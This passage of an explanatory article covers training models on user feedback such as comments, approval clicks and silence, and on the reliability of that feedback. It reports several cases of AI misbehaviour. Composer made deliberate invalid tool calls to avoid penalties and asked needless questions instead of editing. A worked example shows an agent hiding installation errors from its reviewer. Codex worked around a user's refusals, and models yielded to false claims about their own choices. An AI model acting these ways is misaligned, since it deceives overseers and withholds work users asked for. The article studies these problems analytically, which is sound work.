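Training makes "15" less likely and "14" more likely and, unlike a rejection click, leaves the order number alone.

A comment such as "wrong date" is harder to use this way. Hübotter and colleagues found that training worked better if the teacher's prompt left out the original attempt, because a teacher that sees the attempt tends to repeat it. But a teacher that hasn't seen the attempt can't tell which date was wrong. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses this by telling the comment-writing model to make each instruction understandable without the attempt. People commenting on a draft in front of them have no reason to write that way.

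Cursor used a similar method for its coding agent Composer 2.5. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so a single mistake has little effect on the final reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and the update applies only to that turn. Cursor also kept the reward for the whole task. It creates the hints itself and doesn't mention using customers' comments, and it gives no separate figure for how much the method helped. *AdviSD* (2026) also applies self-distillation to single decisions, made by a model that advises another model.

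### Training the model to predict the reason

A model can also learn from a reason by predicting it. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds a written explanation $e$ to each preference pair, saying why the output $y_w$ is better than $y_l$. The loss then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x,\,y_w\succ y_l)$$

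The first part is an ordinary preference loss such as DPO's. The second rewards the model for assigning the explanation a high probability, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this reward. If the pair is the emails with 14 and 15 May, the model has to predict text about dates, which should help it represent how the emails differ. Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't need a model that can revise its work, but it doesn't directly train the model to act on the explanation.

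### Scores alone compared with scores and comments

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logs of real customers' behaviour and messages from Jingyan, a shopping assistant run by the Chinese retailer JD.com. One method rewarded the model for giving a high rank to the product the customer eventually bought. The other was self-distillation, in which the teacher was given the customer's next message and another model's explanation of what had gone wrong.

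| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Customer's concern resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.4% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Comments | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then comments | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mostly improved the recommendations and comments mostly improved the replies, so the two signals complement each other. The figures in the last column may be too high, though, because DeepSeek-V3.2, which explained the customers' messages for the teacher, also judged whether the new replies resolved the concerns. In one example, a customer wanted only clothes that could arrive the same day. The trained model promised same-day delivery but recommended sets from two brands that the original reply had listed as arriving the next day. The judge still counted the concern as resolved.

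Zhang and colleagues also report that their largest gains came on explicit criticism and on preferences the assistant could have inferred, but their results don't support this for explicit criticism. The untrained model and the model trained only on comments each resolved 34 of the 65 test cases involving explicit criticism. The model trained only on purchases resolved 29, and the model trained on both resolved 37.

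*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains in a laboratory setting. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tried a task, received a comment from a much larger model and tried again. The researchers tested two ways of using the comments alongside scores. One trains the model to give its revised answer on the first try, with more weight on revisions that score well. The other trains it to predict the comment. All the results below are for first attempts, made without a comment.

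| Task | Scores alone | Revised answers | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Reading the comments was not enough to improve the model's first attempts. When it read them between attempts but trained only on scores, it solved 35.2% of the logic puzzles on the first try, slightly fewer than when it trained without comments. It had learned to depend on the comments. The detail in the comments also mattered, because results were worse when the researchers replaced each one with a statement of whether the answer was correct. Still, the commenting model had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so its comments may have contained knowledge that an ordinary user would not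 have.

On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for training on scores. The comments were error messages and failed tests, and the teacher also received a correct solution whenever the model had produced one itself. Both were important, since in somewhat shorter runs accuracy was 39.9% with the test output alone, 42.6% with the solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

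They also tested whether the benefit came from better information or from giving each word its own credit, and found that both contributed. When they averaged the pushes into a single number per program, the model did better than with ordinary scores but worse than with word-by-word credit. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, much as Scheurer and colleagues did with revisions, reached only 42.7%. It also lowered the average on four tests of earlier abilities from 43.5 to 41.4, while self-distillation lowered it to 42.4. A model needs some skill to benefit from self-distillation, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with scores alone.

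The form of the comment also affects what the model learns. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) reports on a small model trained on mathematics problems and tested on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each. The model got about 71 of the 360 attempts right after training on scores, 110 when the teacher saw a reference solution, and 129 when the teacher saw a step-by-step critique. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the best point in each training run, chosen using the test problems themselves.

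The model solution did worse because it differed from the student's answer throughout, so training discouraged even correct steps that were only worded differently. The critique copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only what was wrong. When correct steps were marked "This step is correct" instead of being copied, training again made them less likely. Someone who rejects an email won't copy out the good parts, so their comment could have the same side effect. But in an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the comment "Don't include n" on a short program affected only the few tokens that needed to change.

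### Few people write reasons

Most users don't explain a rejection. Zhang and colleagues collected 8,249 cases of usable feedback, but only 673 contained explicit criticism. In most of the others, the customer added a requirement that the assistant could have guessed, and in nearly a quarter the customer rejected the recommendation without saying what to change. In one such rejection, the customer left without replying or buying anything.

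Companies can partly make up for this with volume, and they can use any follow-up message as a comment. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied self-distillation to about 50,000 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, drawn from the roughly 3% in which users showed signs of dissatisfaction or asked for changes. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness. Training on random conversations instead gave 84.5% and 50.7%, and slightly worse results on hard mathematics and coding questions. Real users' messages therefore helped without any scores, but far less than the large model's comments did in Song and colleagues' puzzles.

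Collecting more comments doesn't remove a bias, just as collecting more clicks doesn't. If people who dislike long answers tend to say so and people who like them say nothing, the model will learn to be too brief. None of these experiments compared the preferences of people who comment with those of people who don't.

A menu of reasons takes less effort than a text box, so more people may use it, but it restricts what they can say. When Berger and colleagues' translators skipped a sentence, they had to choose from an incomprehensible source, an ambiguous source, missing knowledge and "other". In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the menu is a choice set, so picking a reason shows only that it fitted better than the others listed. A person who picks "inaccurate" for the supplier email hasn't said that the date was the problem. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting people write freely and having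 a language model sort the messages into types. This keeps the original words, though the model can make mistakes.

### The stated reason may not be the real one

People often don't know why they prefer something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When they explained their choices, nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences that didn't exist. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

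Wu repeated the experiment with AI feedback. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. People objected in only 18 cases (9%). The other explanations varied:

| What the explanation referred to | Cases |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 |
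| The swapped answer | 42 |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response" | 71 |

The figure of 91% unnoticed swaps overstates how often people invented reasons. In 69 cases the explanation still fitted the original choice, and only the 42 that praised features of the swapped answer were clearly invented. The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but not how often they normally do so, because real approval interfaces don't swap answers.

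Having AI models give the reasons does not solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the opposite of their actual answer. Nine almost always corrected the error, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time when only its choice was still there. When a user simply said the other answer was better, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

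The person's real motive doesn't matter for many comments, because a developer can check whether the comment is true. Someone in a bad mood may reject the supplier email and then look for a fault to justify it. If they write "wrong date", a developer can confirm the error by comparing the draft with the supplier's message. Invented reasons are a greater risk with comments about taste, such as "too formal", because nobody can check them in the same way.

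### A comment can carry too far

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and self-distillation makes words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" less likely. The researchers expect the model to write the user's future work emails more formally. That is useful if the user always wants formal emails, but not if this one was for an important client and the rest go to close colleagues.

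These methods control which words in a draft a comment affects better than they control which later requests it affects. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that when a user followed a draft email with an unrelated question, "What is 27\*4?", the training signal was close to zero throughout the draft. Each of Cursor's hints applies to only one turn. But every update changes weights that the model also uses for other requests. Tests of earlier abilities can detect broad damage, such as weaker mathematics, but they wouldn't show that the model had become too formal when writing to a user's colleagues.

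Later feedback can reverse what a model has learned. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on a simulated user who reversed their preferences after 250 interactions, and the model quickly adapted. Learning from comments works less well when many people share a model, because their comments may contradict each other. It is also risky to make a model so easy to steer, because the method can't distinguish sincere comments from attempts to teach the model harmful behaviour.

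People can state the scope in their comment, such as "be formal with clients and casual with colleagues". But the self-distillation loss compares the student and teacher only on the current draft. If that draft is for a client, the part about colleagues has almost no effect on training. To use the whole comment, a developer would have to apply it to other requests, including emails to colleagues, or store it as a readable rule, as CIPHER does with the preferences it infers. Some practitioners would also like separate controls for rejecting one action and rejecting an agent's whole approach, which would record some of the scope without a written comment.

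## Do habitual approvals and missing answers mean what training assumes?

Developers who train on approvals usually assume that a person who clicked "Allow" looked at the action and wanted it, and that a person who clicked "Deny" did not want it. When no one answers, developers either drop the case or count it as a "no". These assumptions are weakest for coding agents, which may ask the same person for permission dozens of times a day.

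### Approving almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave an approval rate of 93% for permission prompts. The rise could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent now proposes better commands.

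A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of commands are fine, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. Plans also give people more to disagree with than commands do, and rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to include a command that anyone who read it would refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

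Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. They also knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% was measured across different people, and those who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even so, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that it would be unwise to treat each approval as a considered judgement.

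### What one click is worth

If people approve a share $p$ of prompts, the most information one answer can carry, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A 50-to-50 split between approvals and rejections gives at most one bit of information per decision. The 97-to-3 split for permission prompts gives at most 0.19 bits, and the 61-to-39 split for plans gives at most 0.96, about five times as much. The actual amounts could be lower, since someone who approved 61% of plans at random would provide no information about them.

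Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a click says about danger. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines the rejection rate of real users (3%) with the paid testers' success at spotting a planted command, and the share of dangerous commands is invented. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{0.136\times 0.001}{0.03}\approx 0.0045$$

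A rejection therefore raises the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 4.5 in 1,000, and an approval lowers it to about 0.89 in 1,000. The table repeats the calculation for early and late prompts, assuming that the overall rejection rate stays at 3%.

| When the prompt appears | Dangerous commands refused | Dangerous per 1,000 approved | Dangerous per 1,000 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | 0.86 | 5.7 |
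| All sessions | 13.6% | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.98 | 1.7 |

On these numbers, more than 99% of rejected commands are not dangerous. People may have had other good reasons to reject them, such as that they didn't fit the task. But a developer who used the rejections to teach a model caution would mostly be teaching it something else.

Approvals are no better as examples to copy. A million prompts would include 1,000 dangerous commands, and people would approve 864 of them. With rewards of +1 for approval and −1 for denial, a dangerous command would receive +0.73 on average, only 0.21 less than commands in general, so training would only weakly discourage dangerous commands.

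### Fatigue, deadlines and the meaning of "deny"

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures for carelessness are probably higher.

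Interviewees approved requests without much thought for various reasons. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved because they were rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, and that a system shouldn't take them as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. The same applies to training, since approvals given just before a deadline look the same in a log as careful ones. There may also be more of these rushed approvals, because people under pressure click faster.

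About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. An approved deletion may therefore be a better sign of careful review than an approved file read, although most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command.

A denial can be ambiguous too, because it may apply to one action or to the agent's whole approach. Suppose an agent asks to read a file of passwords and the person refuses. The agent then asks to print the computer's environment variables, which contain some of the same passwords, and the person, now busy, approves. The log shows −1 followed by +1. Both labels are right if the person was refusing only that file. But if the person wanted to keep the agent away from their passwords altogether, the +1 rewards it for doing what they had just ruled out. One interviewee had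 a similar experience with Codex, which stopped asking after several refusals and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected those refusals.

Some people refuse an action because they would rather do it themselves. One interviewee said this about deleting files, and another about installing drivers or changing system settings. A reward of −1 for such a refusal teaches the model that the action was wrong, when the person objected only to having an agent do it.

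### When nobody answers

A log can also contain rejections that nobody gave. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of Cursor's method for training on accepted and rejected suggestions. An editor plugin logs an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab press. The plugin therefore logs a rejection even if the programmer is still reading the suggestion after ten seconds. Since long suggestions take longer to read, this rule could train a model to keep its suggestions short. The developers didn't have enough users to find out, so their training run used scores from an AI judge.

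Nie and colleagues used a longer time limit for Meta's AI characters, with one model predicting whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. That model did not distinguish users who left satisfied from those who left annoyed. Its scores were still of some use, since in a small study they correlated highly with those of the team's main reward model. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model classified users' follow-up messages as positive or negative feedback, with instructions to lean towards negative if a message sounded neutral.

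Each of these rules gives silence one meaning for everyone. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) showed that the right meaning depends on the person's habits. Participants taught a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides of the screen. After each move, they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions, volunteers usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93, they usually responded to both, and in just six they usually punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones. Some of these volunteers came from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common. Paid online workers who trained the same dog responded to both kinds of move in 151 of 178 sessions.

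The paper describes a teacher by three numbers: the chance $\mu_+$ of staying silent after a move they consider correct, the chance $\mu_-$ of staying silent after one they consider wrong, and the chance $\varepsilon$ of misjudging the move. The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ +\varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu_+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

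The table shows what a learner should conclude from silence, assuming $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and even prior odds that the move was right.

| Teacher's habit | $\mu_+$ | $\mu_-$ | Chance the move was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct moves, ignores wrong ones | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Responds equally often to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Ignores correct moves, punishes wrong ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |

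A programmer who presses Tab for good suggestions and types past bad ones is like the first teacher, while a manager who comments only on the mistakes in a draft is like the third. The manager's silence is close to approval, so a rule that counts silence as rejection records nearly the opposite of what the manager means.

Loftin and colleagues also designed a learner that works out the teacher's habits during training. Once explicit feedback has made clear which move is correct in some situations, the learner can check how often the teacher stayed silent after correct and wrong moves there. It learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. The version that ignored silence still learned the task fully in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treat feedback as numerical rewards. Most of the improvement over those two methods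 therefore came from treating feedback as evidence about which move was correct, rather than from using silence.

Telling people how a system will interpret silence doesn't necessarily help. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 people judge the moves in videos of the game Pac-Man. With no instructions about silence, they gave no answer 30% of the time. After being told that the learner would take silence as approval, people gave less useful feedback, and on one board the learner's average score fell from 413 to 371. Telling people that silence meant disapproval made little difference (the average was 410). The learner did best when it treated silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been told the opposite. But the moves in the videos were better than random, so a learner that counted every move as approved would also have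 improved somewhat.

### Answering once for many prompts

People can also turn off future approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a Codex approval prompt for a script that replaces a word in one file. One option is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The `sed -i` command can edit many other files too, but a person who picks this option may have considered only the file in the prompt.

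By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. About half of active command-line users have written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, permit almost anything in practice.

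Developers have no good way to turn such a choice into individual labels. If the software logs every later command as approved, one click followed by 200 commands becomes 201 approvals, 200 of them for commands the person may never have seen. If it logs only the click, the routine commands disappear from the data and the remaining prompts are a skewed sample of what the agent does. The first option is riskier. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, after excluding cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. These reports show that users did not want some of the actions that were automatically approved, although public reports can't show how often this happens.

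A pre-selected answer biases the log in a less obvious way. For example, "Allow" may already be highlighted, so that pressing Enter approves the action. In the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues, with $\beta = 1$, a person who values an action at −1 and refusing it at 0 approves it 27% of the time when neither answer is highlighted. If the effort saved by the highlighting adds 2 (an invented figure) to the value of approving, they approve it 73% of the time. A learning algorithm that doesn't account for the highlighting will estimate the action's value as +1.

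If every prompt has the same default, this error is the same for all actions, and the learner can still rank them correctly. It can't if some prompts highlight "Allow" and others "Deny", or if a redesign changes the default and the developer pools the old and new logs. Even a consistent default is a problem if it is so strong that almost everyone approves everything, because the approvals then provide little information.

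### Correcting for missing answers

People have reasons for not answering, so answers are not missing at random. If they were, the gaps would do little harm, because the developer would only have less data. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbots tend to react as they say goodbye, and that reward models trained on such signals relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

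The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. If a person had a chance $p_i$ of answering, their answer $y_i$ counts $1/p_i$ times, so that it also stands in for similar people who didn't answer. For $N$ cases, the estimated average is

$$\hat m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{answered}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts for laptop users and 1,000 for phone users. People like 80% of the laptop drafts and 40% of the phone drafts, or 60% overall. They rate 20% of the laptop drafts but only 5% of the phone drafts, because the rating buttons are inside a menu on the phone.

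| Device | Drafts liked | Drafts rated | Thumbs up | Weight | Weighted thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 800 | 200 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Phone | 400 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 1,200 | 250 | 180 | | 1,200 |

The raw share of thumbs up is 180 out of 250, or 72%, which is too high because laptop users gave most of the ratings. The weighted share is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%, which is correct.

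This weighting works only if, among cases that look alike in the log, the chance of answering doesn't depend on what the answer would be. Suppose instead that phone users open the menu mainly when they are pleased. They still rate 50 drafts, but 45 of the ratings are thumbs up. The weights stay the same, and the estimate becomes (800 + 900) / 2,000, or 85%, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 82%. The developer can't detect the problem from this log, because it looks the same as it would if people liked 90% of the phone drafts.

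Weighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of an answer. Once a person has clicked "don't ask again", that chance is zero for the commands covered, and no weight can replace the missing answers. Very small chances are also a problem because they produce very large weights. Hearts on Meta AI's messages are so rare that each would count about 1,000 times, so a few stray clicks could change the result. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that a few large weights can dominate the estimate, and *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the results depend heavily on getting the probabilities right.

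Actions such as copying a reply are harder still to correct for, because the log contains no explicit "no". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a person copies a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to act. People often copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. If the chance of liking a reply is $\ell$ and the chance of acting is $a$, the chance that a person who didn't copy it still liked it is

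$$\frac{\ell(1-a)}{1-\ell a}$$

Suppose 80% of people like a reply, and only people who like it ever copy it. If a tenth of them copy it, there is still a 78% chance that someone who didn't copy it liked it, so the missing copy is almost no evidence of dislike. If nine-tenths copy it, the chance falls to 29%, and the missing copy is strong evidence of dislike.

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to predict whether a user likes a response and another to predict whether the user will act, then uses both to interpret each case where the user did nothing. The researchers tested it on three public datasets with known labels, hiding some labels to imitate users who don't always act. The table shows how well reward models recovered the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

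| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting silence as rejection | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Simple inverse-probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Simple weighting did worse than no correction on the first dataset and barely helped on the other two, because it still counted silence as rejection. ImplicitRM did best on all three, and its advantage was largest when few satisfied users acted. But the users were simulated, and the proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it correctly estimates the probabilities of liking and acting. That is hard to check on real data. If 10% of people copy a certain kind of reply, everyone may like it and a tenth copy it, or a tenth may like it and all of them copy it.

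### What remains when software answers the prompts

Many of these clicks are now disappearing. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and a classifier model allows or blocks most other actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

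Developers can still learn from people's answers to plans, from their edits and comments on finished work, and from the few permission prompts that remain. Someone who sees one prompt a day may read it more carefully than someone who sees fifty. But those prompts mostly appear after the agent has been blocked several times in a session, so they are a poor guide to ordinary work. A developer who replaces the missing human answers by logging the classifier's decisions as approvals would be training the agent to do what the classifier allows.

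The classifier also has to interpret people's earlier approvals. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier post, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because they had approved a similar action before. In the same post, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

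The August post reports that auto mode does better than ordinary users in practice. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison also has a selection problem, because developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

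A human answer would be most valuable for the actions that the classifier wrongly allows, but those actions no longer produce a prompt. Restoring the prompts would catch few of these actions if people reviewed as they do now. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 116 of the planted commands, and the testers had refused only six of those.

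## Do models learn to win approval instead of doing the task well?

An inattentive reviewer adds errors to the training data. When a developer trains a model on that data, the model becomes more likely to produce outputs that people would approve based on what they can see. Anything the screen leaves out can't affect their decision, so training neither rewards nor penalises it.

If the screen for the supplier email hides the supplier's earlier message, people can't check the date, so their approvals can't favour the right one. But they may approve "as agreed, 15 May" more often than "15 May, but please check", and training then makes the model sound sure of a date it has got wrong. The confident wording adds to the draft's approvability, the features that make people approve an output whether or not it is good. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward in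 a way its designers did not intend.

### What the screen leaves out

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of this problem. Let $s$ be everything that happens during a task and $G(s)$ its true value to the person. The person sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log or a summary, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what might have happened. Their feedback then reflects the value the task appears to have:

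$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and trains the model to maximize its average. Two sequences of events that look the same to the person have the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, however much their true values differ. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

The person overestimates a task by $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ and underestimates it by $\max(0, G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a model that does what is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the trained model raises both the average overestimate and the average apparent value. In overjustification, it lowers the average underestimate but also lowers the true value, because it gives up something the person wants in order to look good. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole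 weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

The paper considers the case where what happened fully determines what the person sees. In this case, it proves that if the model with the highest apparent value is not truly best, that model must show at least one of the two failures compared with any truly best model whose apparent value is lower.

In an example from the paper, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. The person dislikes this, so a hidden failure brings the total to −5. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

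The table gives the values for two of the paper's test settings. In the first, installation succeeds half the time, and a person who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the person puts that chance at 90%.

| What the agent does next | First setting: true value | First setting: apparent value | Second setting: true value | Second setting: apparent value |
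|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first setting, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them, which is deceptive inflation. This happens even though the person evaluating the agent suspects that it hid errors in half of the logs that show none. With these values, RLHF favors hiding errors unless the person suspects more than five in six of those logs.

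The person in the second setting is suspicious enough that the agent gains nothing by hiding failures. But an agent that sensibly stops now looks as though it is covering something up. RLHF therefore trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than silence. This problem is called overjustification, and because of it, telling reviewers to be more suspicious is not a complete solution.

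A learner does better when it knows exactly what the person could see and believe. It chose the best action in three of the paper's four tests, though Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second setting above to luck. In the first setting, it still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback on that log can reveal how the person would value each case.

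### When avoiding the task costs nothing

A gap in the training log can have the same effect as a gap on the screen. After training Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions, Cursor took a similar approach with its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor converts billions of tokens from users' interactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. AI Beat covered the method in *The Agent Learns to Dodge* (March 2026).

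Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but ordinary training could produce them without any plan. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the average reward over all tasks is 0.4. A discarded example doesn't change the weights, so it has the same effect as an example that scores 0.4.

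| Reward minus average | Task with a 20% chance of success | Task with a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the task | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Invalid call, discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid call, counted as a failure | −1.4 | −1.4 |

On the hard task, training makes honest attempts less likely. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the invalid call becomes more likely even though nobody rewarded it. On the easy task, the opposite happens. This effect would disappear if Cursor had calculated a separate average for each task, but the post doesn't specify how it calculated the average. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples, as shown in the last row.

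The second problem, which was harder to spot, was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Tab also gets zero reward for showing nothing, but its designers wanted silence when a suggestion was unlikely to help. Composer's users had asked for work, and needless questions waste their time. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function had no point at which asking became worse than editing. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates fall "precipitously" if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, though the post doesn't explain how.

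In a test on live users, real-time training of Composer 1.5 raised the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first is hard to interpret alone because an agent can also achieve it by avoiding risky edits, just as Copilot could raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions.

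Models can also learn to ask needless questions by training on tasks where questions were necessary. The AI developer Reflection trained its Beam model partly with simulated users who didn't always give all the details at the start, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam then began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. This looks more like a useful habit carried into the wrong setting than an attempt to avoid blame.

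Reflection dealt with this by adding two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-praise. The other penalised withholding content, such as by asking a clarifying question instead of answering or by refusing without good reason. Reflection weighted each penalty according to how often the grader's flags matched human labels, then multiplied the results by the original reward. It reports that the model asked fewer needless questions but gives no figure.

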